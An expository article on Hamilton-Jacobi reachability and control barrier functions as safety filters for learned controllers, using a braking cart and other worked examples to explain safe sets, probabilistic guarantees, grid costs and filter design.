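# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions for learned controllers, and their limits under random disturbances

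## Safe sets, safety filters and where learning enters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions are two methods from control theory for proving that an automatically controlled machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, can stay out of danger. Each yields a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every situation the machine can be in. The number is positive where the machine has a safe way to continue. While the machine runs, engineers can use the certificate to replace a command that would take it out of the positive region with a safer one. These methods have drawn new attention because neural networks now fly drones and drive cars, often well, but usually without any proof of how they will behave in the next situation.

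### States, failures and safe sets

Control theory describes a system by its *state*, the numbers that suffice to predict how it will move. A *control* is an input that the machine sets, such as throttle or brake. A *disturbance* is an influence on the motion that the machine does not choose. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write the motion step by step as

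$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the control and $d_k$ the disturbance. They count wind, a worn motor and the plain error of the model all as disturbance. A rule that picks the control from the state is a *policy*, or simply a controller.

A cart rolling towards a wall is about the smallest system in which safety takes any thought. Its state has two numbers, the gap $p$ to the wall in metres and the approach speed $v$ in metres per second. Its control is the acceleration $u$:

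$$\dot p = -v, \qquad \dot v = u, \qquad -a \le u \le a, \qquad a = 2\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The dot means rate of change. Positive $u$ speeds the cart up towards the wall, and $u = -2$ is full braking.

The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, here every state with $p < 0$, where the cart has gone into the wall. (Touching the wall at zero speed counts as a success.) A cart one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s has not crashed, so it is outside the failure set. But even if it brakes fully and immediately, it reaches the wall 0.27 seconds later at about 3.5 m/s, so no control can prevent the crash.

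The stopping distance settles which states are like this. From 4 m/s, full braking takes two seconds at an average speed of 2 m/s, so the cart needs 4 metres. In general it needs $v^2/2a$, and the states from which it can still stop are those with

$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{v^2}{4} \quad \text{when } v > 0, \qquad p \ge 0 \quad \text{when } v \le 0.$$

At a gap of one metre, the highest speed in this set is 2 m/s. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) derive the same curve for a car with $a = 1$ and illustrate the difference between the two sets with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall.

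The region is a *safe set*, meaning a control invariant set that contains no failure state. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed control keeps the system in the set from then on. For the cart, full braking does this. While the cart brakes, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at rate $v$, so the margin $p - v^2/4$ stays constant until the cart stops, and it can then remain at rest.

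Invariance lets a computer verify safety for all future time by checking a condition one moment at a time. But an invariant set can be too small to be useful. The states in which the cart stands still form a safe set, yet a cart confined to them never delivers anything. Hsu and colleagues give the examples of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids collisions by not moving and early self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Designers therefore look for the largest safe set, called the *viability kernel*. For the cart, this is the region just described. For most machines nobody can write it as a formula, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it numerically through a value function.

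Disturbances shrink the safe set. Suppose a slope or a gust can add up to 0.5 m/s² to the cart's acceleration in either direction. In the worst case, the cart then decelerates at only 1.5 m/s² under full braking, and stopping from 4 m/s takes 5.33 metres instead of 4. At that speed, a cart 4.5 metres from the wall is safe on level ground in still air, but unsafe if the guarantee must hold against every such disturbance.

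### The safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the machine. It passes the controller's command through if it would keep the machine in the safe set, and changes it otherwise. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies the Simplex architecture as the idea's formal starting point. In that architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is in danger.

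The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the Air Force had started installing less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce the family of methods.

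Suppose the cart's filter checks commands ten times a second, and a badly trained controller commands full acceleration when the cart is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the cart would be 4.59 metres from the wall at 4.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 4.41 metres. The filter allows the command because the cart could still stop. At the next check, the controller commands full acceleration again. This would leave a gap of 4.16 metres and a stopping distance of 4.84 metres, so the filter steps in. It can switch to full braking, which preserves the remaining 18 centimetres of margin, or make the smallest sufficient change, which is to brake at about 1.13 m/s² and use up the margin. Filters built on a Hamilton-Jacobi value function commonly switch, while those built on a control barrier function usually make the smallest change that satisfies a limit on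 how fast the margin may fall.

Hsu and colleagues split every filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy known to be safe, and an intervention rule. Their central theorem rests on a simple recursion. If the system starts where the fallback works, and the monitor accepts only commands after which the fallback still works, then the fallback works at every later step, even if the filter never uses it. The theorem holds for every task policy, including one designed to cause a crash.

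A filter that overrides only the commands that would take the system immediately out of the largest safe set is the least restrictive at each step, but it does not necessarily intervene least over a whole trajectory. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, defines an ideal filter that minimises the total change to all present and future commands, and applies it to a simulated pendulum balancing upright. For six seconds, the desired commands swing between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. The ideal filter overrides them for roughly the first two seconds, which brings the pendulum to a state from which the remaining commands are safe, and then leaves those commands unchanged. It needs to know every future command in advance, so it serves as a benchmark for working filters, which must decide using the information they have at the time.

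### Why filter a neural network

The obvious alternative is to prove the neural network itself safe, which programs can do for small networks and narrow claims. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the yearly contest among such programs and still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The control examples in their test set are small: a stability problem for a simulated quadrotor has 275 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a family of neural certificates for control has 1,000 to 4,000, and each aircraft collision-avoidance network in the classic ACAS Xu set has 13,000. The largest network in the contest has 138 million, but it classifies photographs, and the programs only have to determine whether altering the pixels of one given picture can change its label. A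 proof that a driving network never causes a collision would have to cover every scene the car can meet and the effects of the car's own actions many steps later.

A safety filter removes the need to prove that the learned controller itself is safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that the check doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes. This is most of the appeal for a network that its developers retrain every week. The filter also lets a learning algorithm experiment on real hardware, because it blocks actions that would damage the hardware.

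Even a correct filter has limits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for some confidence in the controller. If a cart's controller always demands full acceleration, the filter will keep the cart from hitting the wall, but the cart will not do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* adds that most filters deal with things like avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It takes a separate check to tell whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its route within its remaining budget.

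### Four places for learning

The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by what they learn from data and what guarantee they provide. A system with a safety filter can use learning in four places.

- The policy. A network may choose the cart's acceleration after practising in a simulator. For reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics, Schoellig and colleagues enter "none intrinsic" under guarantees.
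- The dynamics model. Engineers often keep a model from physics and fit a correction to measurements. If the filter relies on brakes of 2 m/s² and the real ones give 1.6, the true stopping distance from 4 m/s is 5 metres, and the filter approves states between 4 and 5 metres that lead to a crash.
- Perception. A network may estimate the gap from a camera image. A reading of 4.2 metres when the truth is 3.8 puts the cart on the wrong side of the line at 4 m/s.
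- The certificate. For two state variables a computer can tabulate the safe set on a grid. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at six. Beyond that, researchers train a network to approximate the certificate.

A filter is built to absorb mistakes in the policy, however large, but not mistakes in the model, the state estimate or the certificate, because it relies on all three. A learned certificate is only a fitted function, and Hsu and colleagues say that filters relying on neural network certificates come with no guarantees unless something else checks them.

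### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers in this field state their results as "safe", "safe with probability 99.9%" or "safe with 99.9% confidence". These are different claims, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

A robust guarantee covers every disturbance in a known set, without using probabilities. For example, it can ensure that the cart never hits the wall, whatever pattern the pushes follow, as long as no push exceeds 0.5 m/s². Its weakness is that it depends on this bound, so it doesn't cover a push of 0.6 m/s². Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, objects that such bounds may fail in practice and that planning for the worst case tends to be overly conservative. In one of Lavaei's test systems, no controller can meet the robust requirement, but a probabilistic method finds a controller and gives a figure for how often it stays safe.

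For a probabilistic guarantee, the designer assumes that disturbances during operation follow some probability distribution and shows that the system stays out of the failure set with probability at least, say, 99.9%. This allows a failure probability of up to 0.1%, even if the model is exactly right. The figure means little without a length of time. If the cart stays safe with probability 99.9% at each check, independently, and the filter checks ten times a second, the chance of staying safe for 100 seconds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of them for cars, where the dangerous events are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

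Confidence over samples is about the test that produced the claim. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check a learned safe set by drawing $N$ states from it at random and simulating each one. If $k$ of the runs end in failure, they look for a fraction $\epsilon$ so large that a set with that share of bad states would rarely do so well. Let $K$ be the number of failures among $N$ random draws from such a set, which follows a binomial distribution. The requirement is

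$$\Pr(K \le k) \le \beta$$

for some small $\beta$. They then conclude, with confidence $1-\beta$, that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe. With no failures the condition reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta$, so 2,995 clean runs give 95% confidence that no more than one state in a thousand is bad. The 95% describes the luck of the draw: if engineers repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, at most one repetition in twenty would support a false claim. More samples make $\beta$ as small as anyone likes.

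The test measures the unsafe fraction $\epsilon$ under the distribution from which the engineers drew their samples. A controller in operation visits states under a different distribution, so its failure rate can be much higher than $\epsilon$. Lin and Bansal's system has no noise, so every run from a bad state fails. If the bad states of a learned cart certificate cluster near 4 m/s and 3.9 metres, and the controller tends to approach the wall at that speed, the cart may crash on every trip although 99.9% of the set is safe.

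One theorem can combine several of these guarantees. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) certifies sets in which a system remains for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$. This bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$, because the noise distribution is known only from samples. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with such a pair of numbers.) More data can reduce $\delta$ but does not reduce the noise itself.

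Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use all three. They first compute a core region that the system never leaves under any disturbance in a known bounded set. They then use samples to show, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the system reaches the core safely from a wider region with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They assume that disturbances are independent from step to step and that every part of the bounded set has some chance of occurring. Under those assumptions, if the allowed region contains no such core, the system will eventually leave the region with probability one, wherever it starts.

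## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For the cart, full braking is clearly the best response, so the stopping distance gives the safe set. For a drone among pillars in a gusty wind, the best manoeuvre is not known in advance, so it has to be computed together with the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by treating the control and the disturbance as two players in a game over how close the system comes to failure, and computing the outcome from every starting state at once.

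### The worst moment of a trajectory

The method needs a margin function $\ell(x)$ that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. Engineers usually take the distance to the failure set, with a minus sign inside. For the cart, $\ell$ is the gap $p$. The score of a trajectory that starts at time $t$ and ends at time $T$ is its smallest margin:

$$J = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(x(\tau)).$$

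The older theory of differential games adds up a cost over time. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes how reachability replaces that sum with scores suited to avoiding obstacles and reaching targets. If the score is a cart's smallest distance from a wall in metres, a cart that comes within 30 centimetres of the wall and then spends an hour far away scores 0.3. With a sum, an hour of good clearance could make up for one collision.

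The *value function* is the score when the control does its best and the disturbance its worst:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(x(\tau)).$$

Here $u(\cdot)$ is a control signal over time, and $\delta$ is a rule for how the disturbance responds to it. The inf and sup can be read as minimum and maximum. If $V$ is positive, the control can avoid failure until time $T$. In the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe this as turning a "game of kind", with a yes or no outcome, into a "game of degree", with a numerical one. Choosing a different $\ell$ changes the magnitude of $V$ but not its sign.

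The states with negative $V$ form the *backward reachable tube*. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines it as the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the failure set within the horizon, whatever the controller does. (Some authors also count $V = 0$ as failure. For the cart, that is the case where it just touches the wall.)

A backward reachable *set*, by contrast, contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the final time, so it can miss an earlier crash. The cart's equations do not include a solid wall, so from a gap of 1 metre at 4 m/s, full braking carries the modelled cart through the wall to $p = -3$. The cart then reverses and is back in front of the wall 3.7 seconds after the start. With a final time of 5 seconds, the starting state is therefore in the tube but not in the set.

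*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the states outside the tube form a control invariant set if the horizon is infinite. For systems without disturbance, Wabersich and colleagues make the stronger statement that the states with $V \ge 0$ are the largest such set, the viability kernel.

### The disturbance as an opponent

The opponent in the game is sometimes another agent. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where the analysis treats the second aircraft's controls as the disturbance. More often the disturbance is wind or model error, and the analysis treats it as an opponent to cover the worst case.

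The result of a game can depend on which player knows the other's move before choosing. Suppose a system moves by $\dot x = u\,d$, where the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$ can each be only $+1$ or $-1$, and safety requires $x$ to stay high. If $d$ can depend on the current $u$, the worst case is $d = -u$, and $x$ falls. If $u$ can depend on the current $d$, the controller can set $u = d$, and $x$ rises.

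Reachability gives the disturbance a limited advantage, because it can react to the present command but not to a future one. The rule $\delta$ must be *non-anticipative*, meaning that if two control signals agree up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to that moment. Wind does not actually react to a throttle, but Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that, whatever the machine does, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for it. A worst-case guarantee has to cover that disturbance.

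The order makes no difference for the cart, because the push adds to the acceleration. A push towards the wall is the worst one regardless of the braking.

### From one small step to an equation

Searching over all control signals and all responses is hopeless, but the problem breaks up into short steps. Over the next $h$ seconds, the worst moment of the trajectory is either now or still to come, so for small $h$

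$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\ V\big(x + h f(x,u,d),\ t+h\big)\Big\}.$$

In this *dynamic programming* step, the controller selects $u$, the disturbance $d$ is chosen in response, and the value at the resulting state summarizes everything that can happen afterwards.

The value at the next state is approximately $V + h\,(\partial V/\partial t + \nabla V \cdot f)$, where the gradient $\nabla V$ lists the slopes of $V$ in each state variable. Subtracting $V$ from both sides, dividing the rate by $h$ (which cannot change whether the minimum is zero) and letting $h$ shrink gives

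$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*. It is named after Hamilton and Jacobi, nineteenth-century mathematicians who studied mechanics, and Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of differential games. It is called an inequality because it requires both entries in the braces to be at least zero, with at least one equal to zero.

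The entry $\ell - V$ is the present margin minus the worst margin from now on. It cannot be negative, since the worst margin is taken over a trajectory that includes the present. The other entry is the rate at which $V$ changes when the control and the disturbance both act optimally. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ accounts for the approaching deadline, and $\nabla V \cdot f$ accounts for the motion of the state. The optimised part, $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$, is called the Hamiltonian.

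If the worst moment lies ahead, $\ell - V$ is positive and the rate must be zero, so $V$ stays constant under best play. If the worst moment is now, the rate may be positive, because $V$ can rise once that moment has passed. At time $T$, no time remains, so $V$ equals the present margin $\ell$.

The equation also gives the safest control, which is the $u$ that attains the maximum. If the motion depends linearly on the controls and each control has its own limits, the maximum lies at those limits. The safest control is then an extreme one, such as full braking or full throttle, hard left or hard right, which engineers call *bang-bang* control.

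### Solving the cart by hand

With an unlimited horizon and no push, $V$ does not depend on time, and the solution is

$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad \text{when } v > 0, \qquad V = p \quad \text{when } v \le 0.$$

While the cart approaches the wall, the slopes of $V$ are $1$ in $p$ and $-v/a$ in $v$. With $\dot p = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, the rate is

$$\nabla V \cdot f = -v - \frac{v}{a}\,u.$$

The rate is largest under full braking, $u = -a$, where it is zero, as the inequality requires when $\ell - V = v^2/2a$ is positive. When the cart is at rest or moving away, $V$ equals $\ell$ and the rate is $-v$, which is not negative, so the inequality holds in both cases. $V$ is zero exactly on the stopping curve.

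A shorter horizon gives a weaker certificate. With $s$ seconds left and a speed above $as$, the cart is still moving when time runs out, so $V = p - vs + as^2/2$. At 4 m/s, the tube extends 1.75 metres from the wall for a horizon of half a second, 3 metres for one second and 4 metres for two seconds. Longer horizons don't extend it further, because the cart can stop within two seconds. A cart at 3.5 metres and 4 m/s has $V = 0.5$ over one second but $V = -0.5$ over an unlimited horizon, so it is safe for the first second but crashes later.

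Designers therefore extend the horizon until $V$ stops changing. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found that a horizon of half a second was enough for a simulated blimp among spherical obstacles.

Now bring back the slope or gust as a push $d$ of at most $b = 0.5$ m/s², so that $\dot v = u + d$. While the cart approaches, $V$ falls as $v$ rises. The control therefore chooses $-a$, the disturbance chooses $+b$, and the same calculation gives

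$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2(a-b)} = p - \frac{v^2}{3} \quad \text{when } v > 0.$$

At 4 m/s, the zero level moves out from 4 metres to 5.33 metres, the distance found earlier. If $b$ were larger than $a$, the disturbance could accelerate the cart towards the wall forever, so no state would be safe.

The actual push is usually milder than the worst one. Under full braking, this $V$ changes at the rate

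$$\dot V = \frac{v\,(b - d)}{a - b}.$$

A cart braking in still air gains margin at 1.33 m/s when its speed is 4 m/s. The margin stays constant only under a push of the full 0.5 m/s² towards the wall, and a stronger push reduces it.

### Kinks

The inequality contains the slopes of $V$, but $V$ can lack a slope at the very states where a filter has to act. Borquez and colleagues describe a car heading straight for an obstacle. Steering hard left and steering hard right are equally good escapes, and turning slightly to either side makes the escape on that side easier. $V$ therefore has a sharp valley as a function of heading, with a different slope on each side.

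Ignoring the points where a function has no slope would let in false solutions. For example, in a corridor 2 metres long, many functions are zero at both ends and have slope $+1$ or $-1$ wherever the slope exists. The distance to the nearer end is one, with a single peak in the middle, but any zigzag with the same slopes and end values also fits.

A *viscosity solution* must meet an extra condition at every kink, where the function has no slope. The condition uses the slopes of smooth curves that touch the function there from above or below. With these slopes, the equation must hold as an inequality, in one direction for curves that touch from above and in the other for curves that touch from below. For the corridor equation in its usual form, the single peak meets this condition, but every zigzag fails because of its valleys. Which kinks are allowed depends on the equation, and the car's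 valley, which comes from a free choice between two escapes, is allowed.

Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution of the inequality with its final condition. Wabersich and colleagues point out that uniqueness can fail without a final time. If the margins have a lower limit, as they do on any grid, a constant $V$ below all of them satisfies the time-free inequality, because $\ell - V$ is positive and the slopes are all zero. Under that solution, every state would count as unsafe. Solvers avoid it by using a long but finite horizon or by discounting the future.

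A filter still has to choose a command at a kink. In the car example, a slope estimated symmetrically from both sides is near zero, so it provides no basis for turning. Borquez and colleagues ran their filter with the slope from the left and then with the slope from the right, and the car avoided the obstacle both times.

### The cost of a grid

For most systems, a computer has to find $V$ on a grid of states. The solver begins at the final time with $V = \ell$ at every grid point. For each step back in time, it estimates the slopes of $V$ from neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance at each grid point, changes $V$ at the resulting rate, and lowers any value above $\ell$ to $\ell$. The method works for nonlinear motion and for unsafe regions of any shape, since it needs no formula for the region.

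The price is the number of points. With 100 points per state variable and 8 bytes per value, one copy of $V$ takes:

| State variables | Example | Values | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the cart | $10^4$ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | a steered car at constant speed | $10^6$ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | the blimp of Borquez and colleagues | $10^8$ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | a drone doing flips in a vertical plane | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |
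| 10 | a drone near hover | $10^{20}$ | 800 million terabytes |

Computing time grows at least as fast, and a machine a hundred times faster can handle only one more variable. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) estimates that problems become intractable at about five dimensions.

Researchers use coarser grids where they can. Wabersich and colleagues solved a two-variable pendulum on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. Borquez and colleagues used about 5.6 million points for the blimp, with only 21 along the heading axis. A three-variable wheeled robot took 5.1 million points for a resolution of 2 centimetres and 2 degrees. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for much larger systems, but the result is then a learned certificate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical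 Control* (2026) includes benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

### Splitting a system into parts

Some large systems consist of smaller ones that barely interact. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) worked out when a computer can solve the parts separately and combine the results. Their first example is a car at constant speed, with a position $(p_x, p_y)$ and a heading. The heading affects both coordinates, but neither coordinate affects the other, so the car splits into two overlapping systems of two variables each, $p_x$ with heading and $p_y$ with heading.

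If the failure set is a square, the car avoids it at a given time by being outside the square's range in either coordinate. The unsafe set for that time is therefore exactly the overlap of two smaller unsafe sets, one for each coordinate, even though a single steering wheel controls both coordinates. With 251 grid points per dimension, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, with indistinguishable results. The same method splits a six-variable drone model into two four-variable systems.

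The method fails if the car must be clear in both coordinates and the two parts share a control. Protecting one coordinate may require steering hard left while protecting the other requires steering hard right, but each small calculation ignores the other coordinate's needs. A shared disturbance is less of a problem. Each calculation uses the wind direction that is worst for its own part, even though the wind can't blow in both directions at once, so the unsafe set rebuilt for the square can be too large but never too small.

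Tubes are harder to split than sets, because a tube does not show when a trajectory enters the failure set. The car might be within the square's range in one coordinate now and in the other a second later, yet never hit the square. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the unsafe set for each moment and take the union. That union always lies inside the tube, but it may miss unsafe states. They state that the union equals the tube whenever none of the sets is empty.

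A simple counterexample is a point that can move right at any speed between 1 and 2 m/s, with a failure set made up of the strip from 0 to 0.1 metres and everything beyond 10 metres. The far region ensures that none of the sets is empty. A point starting at $-1$ metre has to cross the strip. But for each moment in the first three seconds, some choice of speeds puts the point outside the failure set at that moment, so the union leaves out this unsafe state. A tube assembled this way needs a separate check before it is used in a filter.

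Another way to reduce the computation, described by Bansal and colleagues, is to treat a state variable as a disturbance. This keeps the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. If the push on the cart represents a changing slope, the cart's model already does this, because it treats the slope's effect as a disturbance below 0.5 m/s² instead of tracking the slope as a third state variable. If the equations of motion are linear, a method based on the Hopf formula can find $V$ at one chosen state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid.

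### Tasks beyond avoidance

The same equation, with different scores, can be used for reaching goals as well as avoiding danger. Hirsch and colleagues list five standard tasks: being in a target set at a final time, reaching a target by then, avoiding failure, and two combinations of these. They add a more general task, in which the system must either reach a target by the deadline or be in a given set at the deadline, and must respect its constraints until it succeeds.

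Solving the two alternatives separately and taking the better value can miss cases where the control is certain to achieve one or the other. Consider a point on a line that moves at $\dot x = u + d$, with $u$ between 0 and 1 and $d$ between $-1$ and 1. It starts at $-2$ and has four seconds either to enter the interval from $-1$ to 1 or to finish anywhere below 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the interval by holding it back, or make it finish above 1 by pushing it forward. It cannot do both, because the point must pass through the interval to get above 1. The control therefore cannot guarantee either task alone, but it always achieves at least one of them.

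In one of their simulations, a drone flies over water in gusts stronger than its motors. From some positions, it can't guarantee that it will reach its landing pad or that it will stay in radio range for ten seconds, but it can guarantee that at least one of these will happen. The equation for the general task differs from the older ones only in its final condition, so one solver covers all six tasks. Its results can also be chained by using the value of a later task as the final condition of an earlier one. Hirsch and colleagues state that none of this reduces the computation needed in high dimensions, and their theory covers only finite horizons.

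### The least-restrictive filter

Once $V$ is in memory, a safety filter is easy to write down. With $u_{\text{des}}$ for the command that the untrusted controller wants and $u^*$ for the safest control,

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\ u^*(x) & \text{if } V(x) \le 0. \end{cases}$$

This is the *least-restrictive* filter, which acts only at the boundary of the safe set. It runs quickly because it only looks up $V$ and its gradient.

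Its weakness is rapid switching between the safe control and the desired controller. Suppose the cart's filter uses the certificate for pushes of up to 0.5 m/s², but there are no pushes, and the controller always demands full acceleration. At the boundary the filter brakes, which raises $V$ above zero. The controller then takes over again and accelerates, which lowers $V$ seven times as fast as braking raises it. The cart therefore alternates rapidly between full brakes, for seven-eighths of the time, and full throttle. On average it brakes at 1.5 m/s², but this chattering would be too harsh for passengers or a gearbox. In theory the switches can become infinitely frequent. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the usual remedy is to hold the safe control for a short time after each switch. If that time is too short the chattering remains, and if it is too long the desired controller hardly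 ever acts.

Borquez and colleagues propose a smoother filter that, at the boundary, chooses the command closest to the desired one among those that keep $V$ from falling under the worst disturbance. This changes nothing for the approaching cart, because full braking is the only such command, but machines with several inputs have more options. For the blimp, which controls both its climb and its turning, the smoother filter reduced control effort and jerk. The filter they ultimately recommend acts before the boundary and limits how fast $V$ may fall, an idea they take from control barrier functions.

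A filter that waits until the boundary to intervene also leaves no room for delay. Suppose a filter using the cart's still-air certificate reads $V$ ten times a second. If it finds 5 centimetres of margin at 4 m/s, it lets the controller accelerate for another tenth of a second, which uses up 82 centimetres of margin and makes a crash unavoidable. The filter in the earlier example avoided this by predicting the next state before it approved a command. In the blimp simulation, the least-restrictive filter let the vehicle cut slightly into the obstacles, which Borquez and colleagues attribute to the finite grid and time step. On the real wheeled robot, they set the filter to switch at $V = 0.05$ instead of zero, and the robot did not hit any obstacles.

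### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee is exact for the game as stated. From any state with positive $V$, the control can avoid failure until the end of the horizon against every allowed disturbance. The guarantee also holds for a real machine under the following conditions.

- The equation of motion is correct. Errors in it are acceptable if they fit inside the disturbance bound. Brakes that give 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 act like a push of 0.4 under full braking, which a bound of 0.5 covers as long as wind and slope add no more than 0.1.
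- The filter knows the exact state. At 4 m/s, with the certificate for bounded pushes, an error of 0.1 m/s in the speed shifts $V$ by 27 centimetres.
- The disturbance stays within its bound. If the cart starts to brake at the boundary from 4 m/s and the push is a steady 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.5, it needs 5.71 metres and has 5.33. Many models of random noise allow values of any size, so no bound holds for certain.
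- The failure set is known in advance, and the filter acts without delay.
- The computed $V$ is accurate. Solvers round off kinks, and Chen and colleagues note that this smoothing increases with the number of dimensions. A filter can allow for it by requiring $V \ge \epsilon$ instead of $V \ge 0$. If the error is nowhere larger than $\epsilon$, every state that passes is truly safe. Wabersich and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.02$ for their pendulum, and their safe set came out slightly smaller than one from a method that plans 20 steps ahead. But $\epsilon$ protects the machine only if it really exceeds the error, and the solver's output alone does not reveal how large that error is.

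## Control barrier functions

A grid solver finds the safe set and its certificate together, but only for machines with a handful of state variables. With a control barrier function (CBF), engineers instead propose a certificate $h$ and then check how fast it can fall. (From here on, $h$ denotes this function, not a short time step.) They check one state at a time, so they don't have to compute trajectories, but they do have to come up with $h$.

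### From the boundary to the whole set

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put the German paper into English. Nagumo's condition is that from every point of the set, other points of the set lie almost exactly in the direction of motion. If the set consists of the states with $h \ge 0$, for a smooth $h$, this becomes a test on the boundary alone:

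$$\dot h \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h = 0.$$

The system stays in the set exactly when this condition holds, provided that the gradient of $h$ is not zero on the boundary. Without the gradient requirement, the condition can hold even when the system leaves the set. For example, if $\dot x = -1$ and $h = x^3$, then $\dot h = -3x^2$ is zero at $x = 0$, which satisfies the condition, but $x$ still crosses to the unsafe side.

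A filter based on this condition alone intervenes only at the boundary, like the least-restrictive filter. *Barrier certificates*, which researchers introduced in the 2000s to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, instead require $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) write in *Control Barrier Functions* that the first definition of a CBF had the same requirement, which is stricter than safety needs because it never lets the margin shrink. With $h = p - v^2/4$, the cart must brake fully whenever it moves towards the wall, even from a kilometre away.

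### The CBF inequality

The modern version lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a *class-K function*, meaning that it is zero at zero and strictly increasing. The usual choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a fixed rate $\gamma$. At a rate of 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink at 2 m/s and a margin of 10 centimetres at 10 cm/s. A function $h$ is a CBF if, at every state in its set, some allowed command satisfies the inequality.

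The proof of safety takes one line for a fixed rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t} h\big) = e^{\gamma t}\,(\dot h + \gamma h) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}\,h(0).$$

If $h$ starts positive, it stays positive. For any other smooth $\alpha$, we can compare $h$ with the solution $y$ of the one-variable equation $\dot y = -\alpha(y)$ that starts from the same value. Then $h$ can't drop below $y$, and $y$ slows down too much near zero to ever reach it. Nagumo's paper already contains a theorem that compares a system with a single equation in this way.

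An older variant uses a function that grows to infinity at the boundary, such as $B = 1/h$, and requires $\dot B \le \gamma/B$. This is equivalent to $\dot h \ge -\gamma h^3$, which is the same kind of condition with a different class-K function, $\gamma h^3$. Ames and Xu's group point out that unbounded values are awkward to handle on a small onboard computer.

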